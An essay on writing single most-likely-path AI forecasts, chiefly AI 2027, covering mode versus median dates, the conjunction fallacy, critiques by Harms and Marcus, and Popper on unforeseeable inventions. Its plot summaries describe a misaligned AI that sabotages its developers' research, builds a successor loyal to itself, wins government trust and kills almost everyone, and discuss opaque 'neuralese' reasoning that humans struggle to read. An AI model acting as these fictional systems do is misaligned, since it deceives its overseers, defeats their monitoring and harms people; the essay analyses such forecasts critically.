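# Most-likely-path forecasts of AI and the problem of inventions not yet made

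## What a mainline scenario is

Some forecasters of artificial intelligence write their forecast as a dated story instead of a table of odds. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research. By early 2026 those systems make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power) 50% faster. In February 2027 China steals one of the company's models. In March two research breakthroughs lead to a superhuman programmer, and by September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. But OpenBrain has failed at alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and researchers find signs that Agent-4 is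 sabotaging their work. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, the successor wins the trust of the US government, and in mid-2030 a merged American and Chinese AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds from weaker systems whose reasoning humans can read. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, arrives in April 2028 and stays under the control of a small group of people.

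It reads like a thriller. Its authors meant it as a forecast, and they give their goal as "predictive accuracy".

A mainline scenario is the detailed course of events that a forecaster thinks is more likely than any other equally detailed course. The level of detail must be equal because each added detail is one more thing that can fail to happen. For example, the bare claim that AI will change the economy by 2030 is far more probable than any story that includes a committee vote. A mainline scenario can therefore be more likely than every other scenario with the same level of detail and still be very improbable.

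A probability distribution, by contrast, spreads belief over all the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on human-level AI arriving in 2027, 15% on 2028, 12% on 2029, 10% on 2030, and 43% on later years that average 2045. The mode, the single most likely value, is 2027. The median, the value with half the probability on each side, is 2030. The mean, the probability-weighted average, is about 2035. All three summarise the same beliefs. If this forecaster writes a story in which human-level AI arrives in 2027, readers see only the mode, which the forecaster thinks is 80% likely to be wrong.

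In a note in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the scenario as "something like our mode" and add that their medians fall somewhat later. In November 2025 the team added a notice to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they did not know exactly when human-level AI would arrive.

A mainline scenario can end in extinction without being a worst case, which is chosen for its severity with much less regard for how likely it is. *AI 2027* says it was not written to reach any particular ending, and one detail of the story supports this. A worst case would have included a superintelligence that can talk people into anything. *AI 2027* treats that power as possible but uncertain and leaves it out, so its AI gets its way through ordinary lobbying, done extremely well.

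The story is also not a recommendation. Kokotajlo and Lifland say outright that they hope it does not happen. The slowdown ending also carries a warning that it is not a recommendation. The team first wrote the race ending, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then asked what would most likely lead from the same branching point to humans staying in control. The slowdown ending is therefore a mainline scenario conditional on humans staying in control, and the team found it harder to write than the race ending.

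Members of the team have made recommendations elsewhere, in quite different wording. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen in support of a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, in a report that uses the words "we recommend" for an international deal between the major powers. Another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo discusses in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, has the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. It even specifies that only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Whether a scenario is a forecast therefore depends on what its author claims for it, not on how detailed it is.

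### Kahn and Wiener, and the reaction at Shell

The practice is much older than the present worry about AI. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book of speculation about the next thirty-three years. They extended long-running trends, including the growth of scientific knowledge, rising affluence and the spread of cities, to produce a "standard world". Kahn called this kind of extension a surprise-free projection, meaning a forecast that continues present trends and admits no unexpected events. He and Wiener also described "canonical variations" on the standard world, in which the world was more integrated, more inward-looking or more disordered.

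Kahn and Wiener acknowledged that a third of a century without surprises would be very surprising. They wanted a baseline, which can be useful even when everyone expects it to be wrong, as long as nobody can say which surprise to include instead. New technology was difficult to handle this way, so they made a separate list of one hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Later researchers have graded that list.

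Through 2026, *AI 2027* is a surprise-free projection that mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, it projects faster progress than those trends imply, because it expects AI to speed up AI research, and it warns that its uncertainty rises sharply from there. A mainline scenario contains whatever its author expects, which may well include a break in a trend.

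Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s, concluded that planning for a single path was not enough. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, he argued that ordinary forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right. Tomorrow usually resembles today, so companies come to trust forecasts that fail at major changes, when they are needed most. Wack's team gave Shell's managers several scenarios, which it built by separating what was already bound to happen from what was really uncertain. One, written before the 1973 oil shock, showed that business as usual would require enormous new oil finds, producing countries willing to pump whatever consumers wanted, and no war or accident to strain supply. Listing these conditions made the future the managers expected look much less plausible, and Wack called it the three-miracle scenario.

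The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, works in Wack's tradition and says it modeled its work partly on Shell's 2025 energy scenarios. CFG's *The future of AI* sets out five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to a runaway take-off, each with two endings. To build them, CFG listed 25 factors, cut the list to nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research. The nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers. CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest.

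CFG considered attaching likelihoods to the results and decided against it. It also dropped futures in which powerful models that anyone can download spread without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for the decisions that policymakers face. A mainline forecaster would have to include the uneventful future if it is the more likely one. CFG's ten endings are meant for officials to test policies against, and they don't show which ending to expect.

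### Kokotajlo's standard

CFG also lists *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a single detailed timeline that Kokotajlo wrote four years before *AI 2027*, as an influence separate from Shell's. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that it probably began at a workshop on short fictional futures run by AI Impacts, a small think tank where he once worked. He aimed to make the story as realistic as he could, in the sense that he knew of no other path that was "similarly detailed and clearly more plausible to me". He wrote a history of 2022, supposed that it had all happened, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued year by year.

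This is a weaker standard than it sounds. The path need not be likely, or even likelier than every alternative, since a tie is allowed. The author only has to have looked for a clearly better path and not found one, which is easy for an author who can't imagine many alternatives. Kokotajlo wrote that at numerous points he settled for a step that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better and had to move on. He expected the real world to diverge from his path quickly. He challenged anyone who might later hold this against him to produce an equally detailed forecast of their own from 2021 that did better. That is a fair way to compare forecasters, but it compares him only with the few who tried.

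The word "mainline" became common largely through a series of conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, began publishing in late 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and others used "on the mainline" for what a speaker expects, as opposed to what the speaker cannot rule out. For example, a researcher might think that governments could cooperate to slow AI down, but not expect it given everything else the researcher believes about governments. Yudkowsky's own mainline ended in catastrophe, and he thought that avoiding it would take a "positive model violation", a helpful event that his model of the world did not predict.

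A mainline scenario can be useful even if it isn't probable, because writing out a single story helps people notice when their beliefs conflict. Some people dislike being asked for a mainline because they have a spread of possible futures in mind and see no reason to single one out, especially on a subject this uncertain. This seems right as far as it goes, since an ideal reasoner keeps every hypothesis and reweighs them as evidence comes in. But suppose someone believes that AI companies will stay in a close race, and also that each company will test every new model for a year before using it. Each belief sounds reasonable on its own, but anyone who tries to write one story in which both hold will soon find them hard to reconcile.

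People write mainline scenarios in large part because working out the details teaches them something. *AI 2027* reports that describing the whole picture brought up questions and connections that had been missed. It compares predicting the strategy of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It could have said only that the AI finds some way to win, but it describes how, and by its own account this taught more about the situation than the usual abstract discussion had.

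A detailed story also gives critics specific claims to dispute. The team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios and asked critics to start theirs at the point where the story first goes wrong. The team has also written an alternative of its own. In the original, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives it two strong American rivals only one month behind, which looked closer to the state of the industry at the start of 2026.

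Readers can also grade a story later if it contains specific predictions. The forecast for mid-2025, for example, was that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. OpenAI's agent Operator had scored 38% on it, and a typical skilled person scores about 70%. A storyteller's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is harder to check because most events in a story have no stated probability.

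### The inventions nobody has made

This works tolerably well while the scenario relies on things that exist, which *AI 2027* stops doing in March 2027. Language models like those of 2025 reason by writing text to themselves, and each word or piece of a word carries only about 17 bits of information. The model's internal state holds thousands of numbers. If the model could pass that state back to itself directly, it might transmit over a thousand times more information, in a form that humans would struggle to read. *AI 2027* calls this "neuralese". Researchers at Meta had published a version of it in 2024, but *AI 2027* reports no known use of it in any leading company's best models, probably because it made training less efficient for a small gain. *AI 2027* forecasts that the trade-off will look much better by April 2027.

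The other breakthrough of that month is a training loop. Developers have a model spend far more computation than usual on a problem to improve its answers, then train a new model to give those answers quickly, and repeat the process. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, learned this way. The story depends on the loop working on tasks where nobody can simply look up whether the answer is right.

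Each of these fills the place of a required invention, one that has not yet been made and that a scenario needs to reach its next stage. Neuralese is also a stand-in invention, a specific candidate that represents whatever will actually fill that place. AI 2027 acknowledges that if neuralese doesn't arrive, something else may do the same job in the story, such as an artificial language that suits machines but is hard for people to understand. It also concedes that the first AIs to automate AI research may still reason in mostly honest English, which would make misaligned goals much easier to notice and the story "importantly different and more optimistic". Whether everyone dies in the scenario therefore depends a good deal on a guess about a fairly technical point of model design.

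The slowdown ending has the same kind of gap, this time in safety. OpenBrain needs a training method that gives an AI the intended goals, where earlier methods had only taught it to look as if it had them. In *AI 2027*, researchers find one by January 2028. They keep a system whose reasoning they can read, try many kinds of training on it, and read its thoughts to see which goals took hold. *AI 2027* describes this search fairly fully, but for the method itself it gives only an incomplete list of techniques that might go into it. CFG's approach treats the same unknown as one of its nine yes-or-no questions, so a set of scenarios can include both answers, while a single path has to assume one.

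The writer of a scenario can guess at inventions not yet made or leave them out. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo says he had to make things up to reach the level of detail he wanted. But a named invention is a very specific prediction, and the real one will probably be something else. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, openly does something close to leaving unknown inventions out. In a method he calls nearcasting, he asks what would happen if transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) arrived soon and was built with methods like today's. This reduces the guesswork, but over many years it amounts to assuming that many capable researchers look for new methods and never find any.

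A writer can also include some future inventions and leave out others without noticing. The plot of a story about superintelligence depends on someone inventing whatever makes AI more capable, so the writer gives those inventions a date and a name. It can proceed without the inventions that would make AI safe, and if the writer leaves them out, some of the disaster at the end comes from how the writer built the story.

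## How the most likely path is chosen

*AI 2027* was written forwards, one period at a time. The first period covered the months up to mid-2025, and each later one described what would most plausibly come next, until the story reached an ending. The whole draft was then thrown away and the process repeated.

Only Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on the project for the first couple of months. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they started because they knew of no good scenario that really tried to play events all the way through. The project took about five people more than half a year of full-time work.

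Kokotajlo told Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that when his team reached the stranger parts of 2027, they would stop writing and run war games. In these, people play the governments and companies in the story and decide what to do next. About 25 of these exercises fed into the scenario. In one, somebody suggested having a very capable AI build a lie detector that works on humans. American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's officials every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made a treaty much more credible. The president also used the device to test his own people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then.

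The team considered turning one of these games directly into the scenario, but wrote their own and borrowed ideas from the games. More than 100 people commented on the December 2024 draft, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging.

Some parts of the path have much better support than others. Its trend lines are best supported up to the end of 2026, and after that the team used their judgement to make them steeper. They had no model for politics. They asked think-tank staff and congressional aides in Washington who would win the 2028 presidential election, found that nobody knew, and chose Vice President Vance as the winner. In an early draft, SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, became law. The real bill did not, and the published story has no meaningful regulation.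 In a note on how the Defense Department pays OpenBrain, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are "not at all confident" that they chose the most likely kind of contract, but that they wanted something specific.

The date was chosen before most of the path was written. At a workshop early in the project, participants had two hours to write their own scenario. The instructions told them to pick the year in which they expected superintelligence, using their median "or mode, if you prefer", and to ask what the world would look like if it arrived in exactly that year. They were then to write towards that date in five stages, though they were allowed to miss it. A path written this way is at best the most plausible one given the date, and someone who doubts the date has little reason to accept the rest.

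*AI 2027* got its date in a similar way. Kokotajlo has since explained that the team first set the story in 2027 because that was his median for human-level AI. While they were writing, further modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028. They considered moving everything a year later but decided that this would take a lot of extra time without changing any of the implications. The team's mode was still 2027, but they don't seem to have chosen that year by searching for the most likely one.

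### Mode, median and mean

In a November 2025 notice, the team described 2027 as their "modal (most likely) year" at the time of publication. Forecasts of this kind normally have a mode earlier than their median. An invention can't arrive before today but can arrive very late, so the distribution usually has a long tail toward later dates.

A common way to model such a wait is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows an ordinary bell curve. Suppose the median wait is 5 years, and sigma, which measures the width of the bell curve, is 0.8. The wait then has about a two-in-three chance of lasting between 2.2 and 11 years. The mode, or most likely wait, is the median times e^(−σ²), which gives 2.6 years. The mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), which gives 6.9 years. A forecaster with these beliefs who writes a story around the most likely date will put the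 arrival 2.6 years away, while believing it has a 79% chance of coming later.

The gap depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. If the median stays at 5 years and sigma falls to 0.4, the mode is 4.3 years. If sigma rises to 1.2, the mode is 1.2 years and the mean is over 10. If two forecasters have the same median, the less certain one has the earlier mode and will therefore write the more alarming story, though most readers would probably take the early date as a sign of confidence.

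The mode also depends on how time is divided into periods. The figure of 2.6 years comes from comparing periods of equal length. If each period is 10% longer than the one before, the most likely period is the one around 5 years. Neither division is wrong, and the median is the same under both, which is a good reason to give the median when someone asks for a single date.

The same lopsidedness affects the pace of events in *AI 2027*. During 2027, the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. The team thinks this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. Five times faster would save less than ten months, while five times slower would add four years. The team calls the story's pace "roughly our median guess", so the story combines a modal starting date with a median speed, plus some details the team chose mainly to be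 concrete. The team's description of the story as "something like our mode" is therefore about as precise as anyone could honestly make it.

Early in 2026 the difference between mode and median caused trouble in the press, after the team released a new forecasting model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected AI to be able to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The team objected, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and others had compared an old mode with a new median. They admitted that they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. Their expectations had in fact moved later, but by less than the headlines implied. In a comparison like this, the forecaster with the 5-year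 median would appear to have delayed the forecast by 2.4 years without having changed a single belief. (The team's more recent *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again.)

### The likeliest step and the likeliest path

Choosing the most plausible next event, over and over, sounds like a reliable way to find the most plausible path. It isn't.

The most likely path can begin with the less likely step. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the leading AI company stays in charge of its own project and a 40% chance that the government takes it over. If the company stays in charge, one of three equally likely continuations follows, so each complete path has a probability of 20%. If the government takes over, events follow one particular course 90% of the time, so that path has a probability of 36%. A writer who takes the likelier step each time will keep the company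 in charge and finish on a 20% path instead of the 36% path.

Throwing away the draft and starting again helps with this, because the writers then know where each choice leads. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reprinted the workshop instructions in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025). The instructions also turn Kokotajlo's standard from 2021 into a test for the finished story. The story passes if an imaginary critic can't name a change, other than removing content, that would make it more plausible.

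But a critic who proposes one change at a time may miss a better path. In the example above, changing only the second event gives another path with a 20% probability, and changing only the first makes the story incoherent. The critic would have to replace both events at once, and in a story as long as *AI 2027*, might have to replace dozens together.

Which path is most likely also depends on how finely the writer describes events. If the three continuations differ only in which company finishes first, a writer who doesn't care about that can merge them. The company's path then has a probability of 60%, which makes it the most likely. Nobody has a good measure of how much detail a story contains, so whether two paths are "similarly detailed" is partly a judgement about which differences matter.

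Dates are even more vulnerable to stepwise writing, which can put them well before the most likely date. Suppose a scenario has five stages, and for each the most likely length is six months while the average is a year. Adding up the most likely lengths gives two and a half years, but the total can be this short only if hardly any stage overruns. If the stages vary independently and each follows a gamma distribution, another standard model for waiting times, the most likely total is four and a half years, and the chance of finishing within two and a half is about 3%. *AI 2027* has some protection from this because its team took the year from an overall estimate instead of adding up stages.

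### The smoothness objection

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, made the best-known version of this criticism soon after the scenario came out. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives his own views, not the institute's, he describes the team's method as repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step, and says that anyone who has built even a bike shed knows how badly this works. Psychologists call this mistake the planning fallacy. People plan for each step to go as expected, so they underestimate how long the whole project will take.

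Harms's examples of what could interrupt the story include large tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a superpower going to war with its neighbour, and the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. Each of these is unlikely in any given 30 months. But if there were twenty such events, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 64%. The most likely story would still include none of them, because a story with no disruption would be 19 times as likely as a story with one particular disruption and no others. Harms therefore calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". He points out that adding a couple of strange events would make it more realistic in one way and less so in another, since those particular events probably won't happen.

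If a story has twelve ordinary steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones did, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8^12, or 7%. It can still be the most likely story. If each step has only one alternative and the other steps keep their 80%, each story that departs from it once has a probability of under 2%. But there are many ways to depart, and the most likely number of departures is two, with a probability of 28%. So a forecaster can, without contradiction, expect about two departures and write a story that has none.

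Harms thinks surprises slow AI development more often than they speed it up, which makes the median date later than the most likely one. A hardware breakthrough could speed things up, but not by as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could slow them down. He put the most likely story at the end of 2027 and the median story at around 2030 or 2031. Public forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, two sites that collect predictions from their users, were similar at the time, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

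Harms still agrees with the team that humanity is likely to lose control of AI. In his own most likely timeline this mostly happens in 2028, and he considers the "race" ending the only realistic one. He also predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway, and he knew of no way to avoid this.

A writer can partly get around this in two ways. The first is to include one disruption to stand for all the possible ones, accepting that it is probably the wrong one. Harms does something like this in his month-by-month comments, where he thinks it decently likely that China has at least blockaded Taiwan by August 2027 and expects the general chaos to have slowed AI down by September. The second is to leave disruptions out and give each stage its average length. Events would still go too smoothly, but the dates would allow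 for delays that nobody can specify.

### What detail does to a reader

A reader who sees only the finished story can overestimate its probability, because added detail makes a story less probable but often makes it seem more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in July 1982 on 115 participants at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that both the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

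An invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, since every future that contains both also contains the suspension. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both. A question about oil showed a smaller effect in the same direction, with averages of 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall along with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman published the results in 1983 and called this kind of error the conjunction fallacy.

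The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the forecasters can't have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one of the two statements. A more charitable reading is that the first group may not have thought of Poland, while the second learned from the question that there was a fairly plausible way for relations to break down. It would be reasonable to raise an estimate after learning that. The mistake would then be the first group's 0.14%, which was too low because they hadn't imagined enough ways for relations to break down.

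The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both probably apply to AI scenarios. *AI 2027* may have shown some readers a route to disaster that they should already have considered, and persuaded others just by being a good story. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible. They warned against using them as the main way to judge probability, partly because a chain of likely steps seems more probable than a failure that could happen in many separate ways, each unlikely. Harms would make a similar point about *AI 2027* four decades later.

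One easy way to reduce this error is to ask for counts instead of percentages. In another of their studies, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the researchers asked a new group about 100 particular men instead, the share making the error fell to 25%. It fell to 11% in another group, who first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55. Scenario writers could similarly ask readers how many of 100 possible futures include a given event, and how many of those also include the next one.

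Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks *AI 2027* persuades readers mainly through this kind of vividness. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he says that people love concrete scenarios and are bad at estimating probabilities from them, and he complains that the team gave no odds for any alternative. He supposes that the scenario needs eight things to happen, gives each what he considers a generous 5% chance, and multiplies. He gets about 4 in 100 billion, and concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

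The complaint about vividness is fair, partly because the team had a talented writer go over the text after they had settled what would happen. Marcus's calculation is much weaker. He treats the eight conditions as independent, which he says is for simplicity, but they clearly aren't. For example, new kinds of AI memory are much more likely if AI is already very good at AI research. If the first condition has a 5% chance and each later one has a 70% chance given those before it, the result is 0.4%, about a hundred million times larger than his. A low probability for one path is also weak evidence about the probability of its ending, because other paths might lead to the same ending.

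His point about delays is better. A late step pushes back everything that depends on it, whereas an early step may just have to wait for the others. He also noticed that the team's own appendix was more cautious than the story. Only one of its three separate forecasts for when AI will be able to do the work of the best programmers puts the chance by 2027 as high as 50%.

### A path to reason with

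Kokotajlo agrees with much of this. When Sun asked him about stacking one probability on another, he said that the chance of exactly this scenario coming true was "extremely small". He called it one branch of a tree, but expected it to have many broad similarities with what actually happens. At the launch of *AI 2027*, he had hoped that it would "rhyme with reality". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Harms's *Thoughts on AI 2027* wrote that a forecast is a best guess from limited knowledge and will fail if there is an unexpected breakthrough or setback, while a good plan has to work across many possible futures.

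So the path is meant as a sample to think with, not a bet that events will follow it. It serves this purpose better when its steps depend less on one another. In the twelve-step story, if each step can go wrong without affecting the rest, the forecaster should expect between nine and ten of the twelve to come true, and the story will closely resemble what happens. If each step depends entirely on the one before, the story stops being useful at the first mistake, which comes on average after about four steps. *AI 2027* is somewhere in between. China's efforts to catch up don't depend on who wins the 2028 election, but nearly everything after the summer of 2027 depends on AI having sped up AI research by then.

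Choosing the most likely path is also in some tension with wanting a sample. A path drawn at random from the futures the team considers possible, weighted by how likely the team thinks each one is, would almost certainly include a few odd events. The writers remove such events when they choose the most likely path. The random path might well be better for learning what to prepare for. The war games come closer to it, since players do things that the writers wouldn't have put in the story. The game with the lie detectors produced a treaty mechanism, a coup and a countercoup, none of which a writer would get by asking for the most plausible next step.

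Kokotajlo says that a real tree of scenarios would remove the illusion of certainty, but it has been difficult to get people to write alternative paths. The prize competition for them drew about 15 entries, which he described as mostly very low quality.

### A second mainline from the same team

Two mainlines can differ by years even when their authors have worked together. In *AI 2027*, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, while in Dean's story, which he posted in November 2025, this happens in 2032. Dean wrote the story over three Sundays and posted it in a fairly rough state to encourage others to do the same.

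Much of the difference comes from where the two stories start. Dean advises writers to begin by summing up in a word or two what the AI companies currently seem to care about most. For *AI 2027* that was agents and coding, so the story is about AI that writes code and soon improves itself. For Dean in late 2025 it was turning AI into products and making money from them. His companies compete for users, because users provide the data that the next models need, and until 2032 his story is about shopping apps, office software, household robots and China's attempts to build its own chip-making machines. Each starting point seems reasonable for the time when it was written, but a forecast that starts from the companies' current priorities and moves forward one step at a time will still reflect those priorities many years later.

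Once AI can do all the programming, Dean's story splits according to how quickly superintelligence follows. He suggests that other writers branch their stories at the 30th and 70th percentiles of their own estimates for automating AI research. This improves on a single path because it tells readers that the writer puts a 40% chance on a speed between the two branches, a 30% chance on one slower than both, and a 30% chance on one faster than both.

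In the fast branch, the United States gets to superintelligence first and eventually loses control of it. In the slow branch, China gets there first and keeps control. Dean adds a disclaimer that he doesn't think China would be better at controlling AI, though a reader could easily conclude this from the two branches. He thinks a fast transition favours the United States, which starts with more computing power, but leaves less time to make AI safe. A slow one gives China time to catch up and gives everyone more time to work on safety. Readers couldn't tell from the two stories alone that speed drives both results.

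By the time he posted it, Dean no longer believed some of his own mainline. After talking to experts, he had moved his estimate for Chinese chip-making machines later, and the date in the story, originally his median, was now closer to his 30th percentile. He had also described robots learning mainly from realistic AI-generated video, but now thought three other sources of training data were each more plausible. He counts these changes as a success because writing the story made him look into the details. Kokotajlo didn't really believe the end of the fast branch, in which the AI gets bored with humans, and suggested a different reason for its values to change. Dean called the endings the weakest part of the story and the hardest to write.

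## Whether future knowledge can be forecast at all

Dean had changed his mind about how robots would learn by the time he posted his story, but he could describe the methods he was choosing among. Stories about superintelligence also depend on inventions that nobody can describe yet. Some philosophers have argued that it is impossible in principle to forecast such inventions, and therefore impossible to forecast any part of history that the inventions affect. If they are right, this is a bigger problem for AI scenarios than for most forecasts, because nearly everything in AI scenarios follows from research.

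### Popper's argument

The best-known version of the argument is in the preface that Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, wrote for *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957. "Historicism" was his name for theories that claim to have found the laws of history and therefore to know its next stages, with Marxism as the main example. Popper had worked out most of the book by 1935. He thought it had shown historicism to be a poor method but hadn't refuted it. The refutation in the preface has five steps:

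1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that makes predictions as physics does.
5. Historicists are therefore attempting something impossible.

The claim that knowledge influences history is hard to dispute. The philosopher Richard McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of antibiotics, whose enormous effect nobody could have foreseen. He illustrates the third step of Popper's argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was outgrowing the food supply. Malthus couldn't know what people would later learn about farming and birth control, and the starvation he predicted didn't come.

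Popper found the second step convincing in itself. If knowledge really grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

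Popper admitted that this wasn't a logical proof, but he claimed to have one, which he published in *The Open Universe* in 1982. He argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine can predict next week's results only by doing next week's work first, and by then the results are no longer in the future. Popper extended the argument to groups of predictors that exchange results, so that it would cover a whole society of scientists.

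Popper claimed only that nobody can predict history to the extent that new knowledge influences it. He thought other predictions were still possible, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition, because Popper counts something as future knowledge only if nobody knows it yet. A professor might similarly tell a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the right answer to a question while not knowing it. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the class can't answer.

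This objection is correct, but it weakens Popper's argument less than it seems to. Mises Wire concedes that the past is full of knowledge nobody anticipated and that the future probably will be too. With that premise added, Popper's argument supports a strong expectation instead of a proof. Popper could hardly accept this revision, because he rejected reasoning from past cases to future ones. And anyone who expects new knowledge to keep changing history is already predicting that knowledge will grow a lot.

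### What, whether, when and with what effect

A forecaster might want to know what an invention will be, whether anyone will find something that does a particular job, when they will find it, or what effect it will have. Some of these are much easier to predict than others, but Popper treats the growth of knowledge as a single thing to predict.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the difficulty of predicting what will be invented. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to explain rims, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the explanation was itself the invention. Fully predicting an invention includes saying what it is, and MacIntyre thought that saying what a wheel is amounts to inventing it. According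 to *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a teaching outline of the book from Dallas Baptist University, he also held that people can sometimes explain a new idea in retrospect although nobody could have predicted it. A historian's good explanation of why an invention came when it did is therefore not evidence that anyone could have forecast it.

The example works partly because a wheel is simple. For most inventions, a description leaves nearly all the work undone. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. A scientific theory can even describe fairly precisely something nobody has found. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to describe an unknown metal with a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. When a French chemist discovered gallium four years later, he measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev suggested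 that he measure it again, and he got 5.9.

A defender of Popper could answer that the real discovery was the periodic law, which nobody had predicted. That seems right. People can describe future findings that follow from ideas they already have, but not ideas they lack.

*AI 2027* could describe neuralese, its placeholder for whatever will let AI models reason without writing text, because researchers at Meta had already published a version. Any invention that a scenario describes in enough detail to show how it works has likewise been partly made already. A scenario that names all its inventions will therefore contain too few new ideas, even if each one is a sensible guess.

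A forecaster needs only a description of a job to predict *whether* something will do it. Chip makers made such predictions for decades. In a shared roadmap, they set targets years ahead for the size and performance of a chip's parts, and marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to reach in manufacturing. Each red target in effect required an invention by a certain date, and the industry later reached many of them. Popper's argument doesn't rule this out, because people can know that a problem will have a solution without knowing what the solution is.

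Dates are harder to forecast. On the morning of 19 September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on repairing a gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when he suddenly saw how to do it. Nobody was better placed to predict how long the repair would take, yet he had no idea that he was about to finish. His experience might suggest that nobody can know how far off a discovery is until someone makes it.

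But this shows only that nobody could have predicted the day. In late 1993, when Wiles was already working on the gap in his proof, a mathematician could reasonably have forecast an even chance of a repair within three years without knowing how the repair would work. The chip makers' dates were also rough. One of the main techniques they planned on, printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, went into mass production more than a decade late.

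Effects can be hard to predict even when the invention is certain. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and one of the founders of quantum computing, gave the podcaster Joe Walker an example in *Against Bayesianism*. A forecaster in 1900 would have left out nuclear energy because physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity and didn't know that it could produce power. If the forecaster had learned by magic that nuclear power was coming by the middle of the century, the obvious conclusion would have been that people would burn much less coal and oil, so carbon dioxide wouldn't build up. The forecaster would have missed the environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power, which today supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity.

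A forecaster who describes an invention by what it does can infer part of its effect from that description. By definition, a training method that reliably gives an AI the intended goals would produce aligned AI wherever developers used it properly. It is less clear that they would use it if it delayed them by six months in a close race.

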